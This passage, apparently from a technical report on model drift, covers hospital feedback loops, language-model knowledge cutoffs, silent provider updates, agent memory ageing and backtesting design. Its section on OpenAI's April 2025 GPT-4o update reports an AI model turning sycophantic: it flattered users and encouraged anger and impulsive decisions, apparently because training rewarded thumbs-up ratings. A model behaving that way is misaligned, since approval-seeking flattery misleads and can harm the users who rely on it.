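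Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. With full trust in the model, its 20% false-positive rate would turn 180 of every 900 survivors into deaths after the first deployment. Mortality would rise from 10% to 28%, which a hospital would surely notice. The simulation shows the direction of the effect better than its likely size. In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), earlier prediction errors again reduced the quality of later models, as Veprikov and colleagues summarise it.

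The most effective remedy in the 2020 simulation was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing only the false records. Part of the benefit may be specific to these data, since excluding flagged patients improved the AUC even without feedback. The researchers rejected random decisions like those in the patrol lottery because doctors would not trust a model that treated similar patients differently.

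Colacci and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, which has warned of deteriorating patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The findings best matched a scenario in which alerts prevented deterioration in about 10% of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. A true risk of 30% would then appear in the records as 27%, a much smaller distortion than in the example above.

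In simulated retraining, each round changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up. The researchers suggest removing patients who had an alert but stayed well, since treatment may have saved them. This could overcorrect. If 30 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated and treatment saves three of them, 73 stay well. Removing all 73 discards 70 false alarms along with the three patients whom treatment saved, so the only flagged patients left in the data are the 27 who deteriorated.

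## Do large language models go out of date in the same way?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. After that the parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so the model ages much as other frozen models do. But users complain of "drift" for four different reasons:

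- The model lacks facts about events after its cutoff.
- It does worse on newer language or newer versions of a task.
- The provider has changed the model but kept its name.
- The model is the same, but an application has built up a store of memories around it.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

A language model trained on old data can lack recent facts but still answer questions about them when given the relevant text. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, pretrained small language models on news up to different years, then tested them on who held various government posts in 2019. The earlier the training data ended, the worse the answers were. But when each question came with the news article that contained the answer, a model trained through 2008 did as well on questions from 2009 as a model trained through 2009.

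Developers usually publish one cutoff date for a model, but its knowledge often becomes sparse before then. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events since 2021 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that date was September 2023, although the published cutoff was July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021.

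The average score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell in two steps, from 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps reflect separate stages of training. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 29% to 47% at the first step, so part of that drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

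More recent tests show that a model's statements about its own knowledge are a poor guide to what it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. When measuring knowledge, they left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 picked the correct value for 76% of the remaining facts, compared with about 27% for guessing. But when it also had to state whether it knew the value, it chose "I know" for only 38% of all the facts. It was right about 61% of the facts it marked as unknown.

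Telling GPT-5 to answer as if on an earlier date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy. Testing a language model's forecasts on past events may therefore measure its memory, even if it responds that it doesn't know what happened.

The cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on economic questions about dates after mid-2021. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues estimated October 2023 from their news questions. A likely reason is that thousands of pages report a major news event, while few record a particular month's exchange rate.

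Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a clinical guideline. Models' accuracy declined roughly linearly as the newer edition became more recent, with no sharp drop at their training cutoffs. The researchers suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because more people have cited them. A model can sometimes also infer a new recommendation it has never read, which would make any drop at the cutoff less sharp.

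The same models were only 25 to 54% as accurate when asked what earlier editions recommended as when asked about current recommendations. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found a similar mixture of dates in small open models. Their answers about 18 regularly changing facts matched different years, some well before the cutoff.

### Newer language and newer tasks

Lazaridou and colleagues also measured how well models predict newer text. They trained one model on articles up to September 2017, and another on the same amount of text, including articles from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both on other articles from those two years. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 16% higher on another and 8% higher on scientific abstracts, and the gap grew month by month. Predictions of names and numbers deteriorated fastest. A model about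 60% larger had lower perplexity throughout but deteriorated at the same rate.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured the effect on eight practical tasks. They trained GPT-2 on labelled examples from one period and tested it on another. Their *temporal degradation score* summarises how many points of performance a model loses for each period between the two. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. They first calculate

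D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

where sign is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. Without it, losses on either side of the test period would both count as positive and form a V instead of a line. Suppose models trained on 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 score 70, 75, 80 and 76 on data from 2019. The values of D are −10, −5, 0 and 4, and the best straight line through them rises by 4.7 points a year. The final score is the average of these slopes over all test periods.

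| Task | Points lost per period |
|---|---|
| Political party of a tweet's author | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| News summaries | 1.38 |
| Type of name in a tweet (person, organisation or place) | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

The periods range from one year to several, so the scores are not strictly comparable between tasks. Two tasks on tweets had very different results, which means the age of the language alone can't explain the decline. Some of the loss on political tweets may come from label shift, because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

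These figures describe models that are now obsolete, and recent evidence of this kind of ageing is weaker. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine recent models on puzzles posted online. All nine did worse on the 56 newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 percentage points. But six of them did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, so there was no steady decline.

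Only three of the nine drops were more than twice their standard error. Two of those were for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but the newest puzzles are no later than those models' stated cutoffs. That leaves Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from 54.9% to 36.5%, possibly because the newest puzzles were harder. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that models' forecasts of news events got gradually worse from month to month, which could also be due to older knowledge, harder questions or both.

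### Continued pretraining

Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive. *Continued pretraining*, a form of incremental updating, instead trains an existing model further on newer text. For specific tasks, it may not help much. A GPT-2 model that Luu and colleagues trained on labelled tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on the political task in 2020. Continued pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score to 50.8, while training on labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0. On a task with scientific abstracts, continued pretraining on recent papers raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, but papers from before 2000 raised it to 66.4, so the gain came mostly from training on more scientific text, whatever its date.

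Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of continued pretraining over time, *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on one month of pages, then updated it on each later month in turn. Retraining from scratch about every two years took 2.6 times as much computation as these updates.

Li and colleagues compared every model with one trained on all the months together. The table shows how much higher a model's perplexity was, on a logarithmic scale where 0.1 means about 10%.

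| Method | Months before the cutoff | Month of the cutoff | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on new text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates with half old text and a falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new text caused catastrophic forgetting of older pages. Replaying old text in half of each update almost eliminated the forgetting but made the model slightly worse on the newest month. No method helped much on later months, where perplexity was 16 to 18% higher in every case. The comparison slightly favors updating, because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year old when it is tested. On 22 general tests, the updated model scored 49.3, compared with 50.6 for the model trained on everything.

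Whether replay helps depends on how quickly a subject changes. It improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum and of the manual for NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It made predictions worse for the programming forum Stack Overflow and for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the software. A single replay ratio for the whole web will therefore be too high for some subjects and too low for others.

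### What web search repairs

Search gives the model recent text without changing its parameters. Lazaridou and colleagues found early evidence that this can work. When a recently coined word first appeared in an article, their model's perplexity on it was 695. At the word's second appearance, perplexity was 76 if the first was still within the text the model could use, and 2,719 if it was not.

Search is less reliable when the model has to find the right text and choose between sources. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current medical guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, while the other lowered it to 76.6%. Both raised its accuracy on past guidelines, but even the better one only raised it from 37.7% to 51.9%. In one failure they examined, the search found the correct guideline, but other pages contradicted it and the model gave the wrong answer.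 Newer models may handle such conflicts better.

Giving a model more text does not always improve its forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a few passages from news articles greatly improved forecasts, but the gains levelled off at about five passages. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news made some forecasts worse, because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

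Search also can't help if nothing prompts the model to use it. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The question didn't indicate that the answer had changed, and the model relied on older American standards without mentioning that the level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024.

### A changed model under the same name

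A provider can replace a model without changing its name, and applications that use it then receive different answers overnight. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. Each version had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

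When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in March but about four in June, usually just "No". The June version classified almost 99% of the numbers as not prime, so it was right about half the time. On another arithmetic task, 68% of GPT-4's answers differed between the two versions.

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability. Models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, which developers rarely repeat, while later fine-tuning affects which abilities they display. The first version of the study also used only primes to test whether GPT-4 could recognise them, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. When the critics added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that GPT-4 almost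 always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June.

The 84.0% comes from a revised version of the study that includes both primes and non-primes, but it is still weak evidence of mathematical skill. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors, but about two thirds of the non-primes in the study's range end in 5 or an even digit, so a rule based only on the last digit would also score about 84%. The test can't show whether GPT-4 used such a rule.

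The distinction matters less to someone whose software has stopped working. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes coming to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without warning and disrupts the application built on it. Both GPT-4 versions are long out of date, so the study is now useful as an example of predictive churn, not as a measure of current models.

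### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a provider's update going wrong is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The model became *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

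OpenAI updates such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training without each change, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

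Before release, the update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training now rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead with the release.

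By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numerical results looked good.

### Memory that builds up around a frozen model

Many AI agents keep notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. Their answers can therefore get worse even if nobody changes the model. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built a benchmark called AgingBench to measure four ways in which this happens:

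- *Compression*: summarising or rewriting the notes removes details that turn out to matter later.
- *Interference*: similar entries accumulate, and the agent uses the wrong one, such as another client's budget.
- *Revision*: a fact changes, but the agent still gives the old value.
- *Maintenance*: an operation on the system, such as replacing the model that writes the notes, removes information it had kept.

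The researchers generated artificial histories in six settings, including research, software planning and household budgets. Most histories had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. At ten points from session 8 to session 50, they asked questions with known answers. They measured maintenance by replacing the model at session 30 and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run. They tested ten memory systems, and the table shows six of them running on gpt-6-luna, one of the newer models in the study.

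| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost to interference | Outdated values given | Extra facts lost after model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history with simple search | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |
| Notes managed by the model | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
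| Repeatedly consolidated notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

Systems that keep everything lose few facts but often retrieve an old value, while those that repeatedly rewrite a short memory keep track of the latest values but drop facts that never changed. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that no system was best on all four measures, though some came close. With claude-haiku-5.5, notes managed by the model had losses of 4% or less on every measure, so serious ageing over 50 sessions is not inevitable.

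A better model improves only the steps that the model itself performs. With model-managed notes, the share of missing facts was 76% for the older gpt-4o-mini and 9% for gpt-6-luna. With simple search, both models lost 37 points to interference, because the search often did not return the right entry.

To find the source of an error, the researchers replaced parts of the system with perfect versions. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly, 70% when a perfect search picks entries from its memory, and 95% when it sees the relevant parts of the original conversations. Search then accounts for 20 points of the error, poor note-taking for 25, and the model's use of the evidence for the remaining 5. Better search would reduce the search errors but could not recover details missing from the notes.

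The scores probably overstate how well these systems would do in practice, because the researchers named the fact they wanted in each question. When they instead requested a task that depended on the fact, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy fell. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the systems asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

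## How should a model be tested for instability before release?

Developers usually test a model before release by training it on a random share of the data and scoring it on the rest. This *random split* hides instability because the training and test data come from the same period.

Suppose half of a hospital's nurses fall ill for one week in March, and every wait that week is 20 minutes longer than usual. A random split that puts 80% of all visits in the training set will put about 80% of that week's visits there and the rest in the test set. A flexible model with an input that identifies the week, such as the date, can learn about the extra 20 minutes and forecast that week's test visits well. Once in use, however, it has to forecast waits in weeks it has no examples from. The model's unfair advantage in testing is called *time leakage*. A *backtest* removes it by training the model on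 data up to a past date and testing it only on later data.

### How far a random split can mislead

The best-known measurement comes from computer security. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-examined two published detectors of Android malware on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They compared ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the apps at random, with training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. An extended version by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps and tested on four later years. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

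| Study | Detector | Random split | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin (linear) | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid (random forest) | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin (linear) | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of every family in the training set, but a deployed detector also has to classify programs from new families.

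Two other mistakes can inflate the scores. If the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, a detector can learn to recognise an app's age instead of its purpose. An unrealistic share of malware also distorts the F1 score. When MaMaDroid was trained on data that were 90% malware, it scored 0.96 on later apps if 90% of them were malicious, but 0.30 if 10% were. The 0.96 is barely better than the 0.95 it would have scored by flagging every app.

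Part of the fall in the table is due to smaller training sets rather than leakage. The time-ordered detectors learned from one year of apps, while the cross-validated ones learned from nine tenths of the whole collection. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) separated the two effects by adding a second random test with training sets as small as those in the time-ordered test. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, this random test still overstated the AUC by 0.023 on average, though it did so in only eight of them. On 92 datasets of currency prices, which should contain no lasting pattern to exploit, the difference was −0.006.

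Malware is therefore closer to a worst case than a typical one, probably because its writers change it to escape detection. The size of the error also varies in other recent studies. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), on forecasts of how widely items such as online posts will spread, reports striking inflation on one dataset but says the amount depends on the data. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) reports an R² of only 0.239 on later computing jobs and warns that scores on random splits benefit from having the same users and applications in both the training and test sets.

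### A worked plan with 156 cells

A single time-ordered split is better than a random one, but its result depends on the split date. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) call this "temporal luck" in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They trained five malware detectors on one year's data and tested them on the next year's. The table gives the average F1 score over each test year for three of the five.

| Detector | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean |
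|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

A backtest should use many cutoff dates, because a team that tested only on 2018 data would have chosen MalScan, which was the worst of the three in every other year.

Suppose a hospital has 36 months of visits with known outcomes and plans to train each model on 12 months of data. The backtest has five steps:

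1. Sort the visits by the date on which the model would have made its forecast.
2. Place a cutoff at the end of each month from month 12 to month 24, which gives 13 cutoffs.
3. At each cutoff, train the model on the previous 12 months with five different random seeds. This takes 13 × 5 = 65 training runs.
4. Test every model on each of the 12 months after its cutoff, when it is 1 to 12 months old.
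5. Arrange the results by cutoff and age in a grid of 13 × 12 = 156 cells, with five results in each.

The grid is a version of the drift matrix described earlier, with model ages as its columns. The cutoffs stop at month 24 so that every age has 13 results. Those results come from 13 consecutive months, so every age is tested in every season. If the cutoffs continued to month 35, the youngest ages would have extra results from the third year, and a change in that year could look like an effect of age.

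For the date in the first step, Chow and colleagues recommend using the day an app store published each app, because old malware often reappears years after its creation. The date on which the scanning service VirusTotal first received an app was a poor substitute. On a scale where 1 means identical, the monthly pattern of those dates had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.23 to that of Google Play's publication dates. A hospital should similarly use the time a patient arrived, not the time someone completed the record.

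In the third step, testers must build the model using only information from before the cutoff. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leakage, warns about inputs calculated partly from future observations. A patient's average wait over all visits, for example, includes visits that haven't happened yet. Some leaks matter much more than others. In Roth's tests on 2,047 datasets without a time order, scaling the inputs with the help of the test data changed the AUC by less than 0.005, but using test scores to choose between models inflated it by 0.040. Testers should therefore also choose the model's settings using only data from before the cutoff.

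### Outcomes that arrive late

A team can't train on cases whose outcomes it doesn't know yet. If outcomes take two months to arrive, the team can't train a model on visits up to the end of month 12 until the end of month 14. The model's first month of use is month 15 at the earliest, when it is already three months old. The backtest should therefore leave out ages 1 and 2, which removes 26 of the 156 cells.

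Antivirus programs take about a year to settle on whether an app is malicious, so Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016, which made its labels reliable. But a detector built at the end of 2014 would have had to learn from less settled labels for its newest apps, so even the time-ordered scores may be slightly too high.

### What to record in each cell

A model can keep its average accuracy while other properties change, so each cell needs several measures.

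| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Error | the average error, in units that matter to users |
| Spread of errors | the 10th and 90th percentiles of the individual errors |
| Calibration | predicted total divided by actual total, overall and for high-risk cases |
| Fairness gaps | each group's error rates, and which group does better |
| Weight signs | whether each important weight is positive or negative (once per model) |
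| Churn | share of cases on which the model and its planned successor disagree |

The successor is the model trained one retraining interval later. If the hospital plans to retrain every three months, it should compare the model from month 12 with the one from month 15, on visits after month 15.

Reading the grid by calendar month gives the comparison of old and fresh models described earlier. Month 25, for example, is a test month for models from 12 cutoffs, aged 1 to 12 months.

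*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library that produces similar grids for tabular data. The library trains tree-based models on each period, or on all periods up to that point, and tests them on every period.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

The five seeds show how much the results vary when the data stay the same. Suppose the models from months 12 and 15 disagree on 6% of visits, but two models from month 12 with different seeds disagree on 5%. Most of the churn would then have occurred even without new data, and a less random training method would reduce it more than a change in the retraining schedule. Similarly, if a weight changes sign between seeds, a change of sign between cutoffs is weak evidence that the hospital has changed.

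The team should report all five results, not just the best one. Choosing the best of ten seeds inflated the AUC by 0.016 in one of Roth's experiments and by 0.045 in another, although the effect almost disappeared in datasets with at least 5,000 rows.

Some methods, such as ridge regression, usually give the same model whatever the seed. For these, the team can instead fit five models to random resamples of the training data, drawing whole days at a time to keep visits from the same day together. This measures the noise from having a limited sample, which changing the seed doesn't measure for any method.

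### Shuffled dates as a baseline

The backtest also needs a baseline that shows what the grid would look like if nothing changed over time. To get one, the team shuffles the dates among the visits and repeats the whole procedure. Each visit keeps its inputs and outcome, and each month keeps its number of visits. The team must calculate inputs that depend on earlier visits, such as the length of the queue, before the shuffle.

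In the shuffled data, a model's expected error is the same at every age, so any slope is due to chance or a mistake in the procedure. With 19 shuffles and one seed each, the baseline takes 13 × 19 = 247 more training runs. By chance alone, error would rise faster with age in the real data than in all 19 shuffled versions at most 1 time in 20.

Shuffling individual visits brings back the leak described at the start of this section, because visits from the week when the nurses were ill end up in both training and test months. The average gap between the real and shuffled results therefore includes this leak as well as ageing. Shuffling whole weeks keeps those visits together and gives a fairer baseline.

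Neither version can identify the cause of ageing, because shuffling removes lasting drift and seasonal effects along with the temporary influences described earlier. A 12-month curve may also be too short to show whether the error levels off.

### Why the usual confidence intervals are too narrow

For each age, the backtest gives 13 results, one per cutoff. The usual standard error divides their standard deviation by √13, which assumes the results are independent. They aren't, because models from two neighbouring cutoffs share 11 of their 12 training months.

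Suppose the results vary only because of noise in the training data, and the correlation between two results equals the share of training months they have in common. The 13 results then contain about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Their correlation also makes their standard deviation too small. Together, these effects make the calculated standard error less than a quarter of its true size. The understatement is usually smaller in practice, because each result also contains noise from a different test month.

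Ordinary cross-validation has the same weakness. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases. Roth found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time. Using the standard deviation between folds, without dividing it by the square root of the number of folds, raised this to about 87%.

A similar precaution for the backtest is to report the mean and full range across cutoffs, without treating the range as a confidence interval. The training windows are independent only if the cutoffs are 12 months apart, which leaves two cutoffs, at months 12 and 24. Three years of data therefore can't give a precise estimate of how fast a model ages, however many cells the grid has.

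### How much past data to use for estimating today's error

The team also needs to know how large the model's error is now. Deciding how many past months to average the error over involves the same trade-off as choosing a training window. Han and colleagues developed a method that chooses this evaluation window from the data.

For each window of the last k months, let m_k be the average error, v_k the standard deviation of the individual errors and n_k the number of cases. The method calculates two terms. The first measures noise:

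noise(k) = v_k · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n_k) + 8M ln(2/δ) / (3(n_k − 1))

where M is the largest possible range of the errors and δ is a small probability that sets how cautious the method is. The second term looks for signs that the window contains outdated data. It compares the window with every shorter window i and subtracts the difference that noise could explain:

shift(k) = the largest value of |m_k − m_i| − noise(k) − noise(i), or 0 if none is positive

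The method then chooses the window with the smallest sum of the two terms.

Suppose a hospital has 100 test visits a month, and the standard deviation of the errors is 15 minutes. The table uses δ = 0.1 and M = 0, the settings from the paper's experiments, and shows only three windows for simplicity.

| Window | Average error (minutes) | Noise | Shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21 | 3.67 | 0 | 3.67 |
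| 3 months | 20 | 2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 12 months | 14 | 1.06 | 2.82 | 3.88 |

The 1-minute difference between the two shorter windows could easily be noise. The 6-minute difference between the 3-month and 12-month windows exceeds the 3.18 minutes that noise could explain, which leaves a shift of 2.82 minutes. The method uses the 3-month window and estimates the current error at 20 minutes, whereas averaging over the year would have given 14 minutes.

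Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimate is close to the best that any window could offer. It misses the true current error by at most three times the smallest sum of noise term and true shift for any window. A window's true shift is the largest difference between the expected error now and in any of its months. The method doesn't require knowing how fast the data change, but the proof assumes that cases are independent and that errors have a known maximum range. The experiments set M to 0, which removed a part of the noise term that the proof requires.

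The experiments also used the method to choose between models, by applying it to the difference between two models' errors. A knockout tournament compared models in pairs until one remained. The two tasks were estimating the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints over 200 weeks and predicting the prices of 211,432 apartments sold in Dubai over 192 months. The table compares the method with fixed evaluation windows, and lower scores are better.

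| Evaluation window (weeks or months) | Preprints, excess error (thousandths) | Apartments, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the method | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The method was never the best, but it avoided the large errors of the windows that suited only one task. A fixed window of 16 did equally well on both tasks, though nobody could have known that in advance.

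### Should unstable features be dropped?

Vela and colleagues didn't test their advice to exclude features with erratic importance. It can backfire when the erratic feature is correlated with another.

Suppose waits depend equally on the queue and on ambulance arrivals, with a true weight of 1 for each on standardised scales. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so both weights change erratically when the hospital retrains the model. If the team drops ambulance arrivals, the queue's weight rises to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and becomes steadier, while the mean squared error rises by only 0.19.

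The city then sends many ambulances elsewhere, and the correlation falls to 0.2. The best weight for the queue alone is now 1.2, but the frozen model still uses 1.9, and the loss from dropping the feature grows from 0.19 to 1.45. A model that kept both inputs and had estimated their weights well would not incur this loss. The same can happen if the team removes a sensitive feature such as gender, one of the erratic features in Vela and colleagues' hospital data. Correlated inputs can then carry part of gender's effect, which makes that effect harder to notice.

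Dropping features can also reduce accuracy, since the most informative ones are often the first to go out of date, as Holzinger and Colletti argue. A smaller model isn't necessarily more stable. Kan and colleagues cut Drebin's features from more than two million to the 10,000 with the largest weights. The detectors performed about as well as with the full set, but their performance still declined over time.

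Developers can sometimes redesign a feature instead of removing it, as Fernández-Narro and colleagues suggest. For example, a hospital might replace the number of children in the queue with the number per doctor, which would still be informative after the hospital hired more doctors.

To decide whether to drop a feature, the team can run the backtest with and without it and compare the errors in the same test months. But if the team uses the grid to make many such choices, the winning scores will be partly luck. To guard against this, it can make its choices without looking at months 31 to 36, which leaves 135 cells for choosing and 21 for a single final check.

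### Acceptance limits

The limits should apply to the oldest age that a model will reach in use, which is usually longer than the planned retraining interval. Suppose the hospital retrains every six months, outcomes take two months to arrive, and checking a new model takes another month. Each model is then three months old when it enters use and nine months old when the next one replaces it.

The team then decides how large an error the hospital can tolerate, for example an average of 18 minutes, and counts how many cutoffs stay within that limit at each age. Invented results might look like this:

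| Model age | Cutoffs within the limit |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 13 of 13 |
| 6 months | 12 of 13 |
| 9 months | 9 of 13 |
| 12 months | 5 of 13 |

If the model is retrained every six months, it fails the limit for 4 of the 13 cutoffs by the time it is replaced. Retraining every three months would keep its age to six months or less, and in that range it fails for one cutoff. Whether one failure is acceptable depends on how serious an error would be, and 13 overlapping results are weak evidence that failures will stay rare.

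An error limit in minutes is more useful to a hospital than Vela and colleagues' limit of twice the starting error, which is stricter for models that start out more accurate. The team should also set limits for calibration, each group's error rates and churn. If a limit is smaller than the usual difference between seeds, whether a model passes depends mostly on its seed.

A model has to pass at every age up to the maximum, because performance doesn't always fall steadily. In *McNdroid* (2026) and *LAMDA* (2025), two benchmarks for Android malware detection, detectors scored better on some later years than on earlier ones.

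The retraining interval can also determine which model is best. Pendlebury and colleagues found that Drebin did better than a neural network for the first few months, but the network had the higher *area under time* over two years, 0.64 against 0.58. This measure is the average of the monthly scores, with the first and last months counting half. For a detector retrained every three months, Drebin would be the better choice despite its lower two-year average.

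### Events without precedent

A backtest can only include events that have already happened. Even if the three years of data contain no severe disruption, the chance of one could be as high as 63% a year. At that rate, three quiet years in a row would still occur 5% of the time, assuming the years are independent.

Even a past disruption may be a poor guide to the next one. Fernández-Narro and colleagues tested models that used notes from 2.6 million emergency calls in Spain's Valencia region to predict which cases were life-threatening. Every model scored unusually well on calls from 2020, regardless of its training data. The researchers attribute this to lockdown reducing the variety of emergencies, which made them easier to classify. In the Perth hospitals discussed earlier, by contrast, frozen models did much worse once COVID-19 spread there.

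The team can also test the model on invented disruptions, such as twice as many arrivals or a missing input. These tests show how its forecasts would change, but not how accurate they would be, because nobody knows how long patients would wait in those conditions.

The historical data also come from before the model was in use, so they can't show how staff will respond to its forecasts. A trial that hides the model's live forecasts from staff would test it on new data, but the forecasts affect staff only once they start using them.

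## How can instability be detected while a model is in use?

The most direct way to detect instability is to compare a model's predictions with what later happens. Small changes take many cases to detect, because chance alone can make a model look slightly worse for a month. Outcomes can also arrive late, or change because people acted on the predictions. Teams therefore also monitor inputs and predictions, which are available immediately but less informative.

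### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a model has been wrong in 10% of cases and its error rate rises to 12%. The number of cases needed to detect the rise in a single test is

n = ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new error rates. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The answer is about 1,470 cases. A jump to 20% would take only about 70.

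If a group makes up 5% of cases, collecting 1,470 cases from that group takes about 29,000 cases overall. Small fairness gaps can therefore go undetected for years in a small hospital. Large gaps are easier to find if someone checks the group separately. If the group's error rate rises from 10% to 30% while everyone else's stays at 10%, the overall rate rises only to 11%, and detecting that change takes about 5,700 cases. Detecting the rise within the group takes only about 25 of the group's cases, which arrive within the first 500 or so cases overall.

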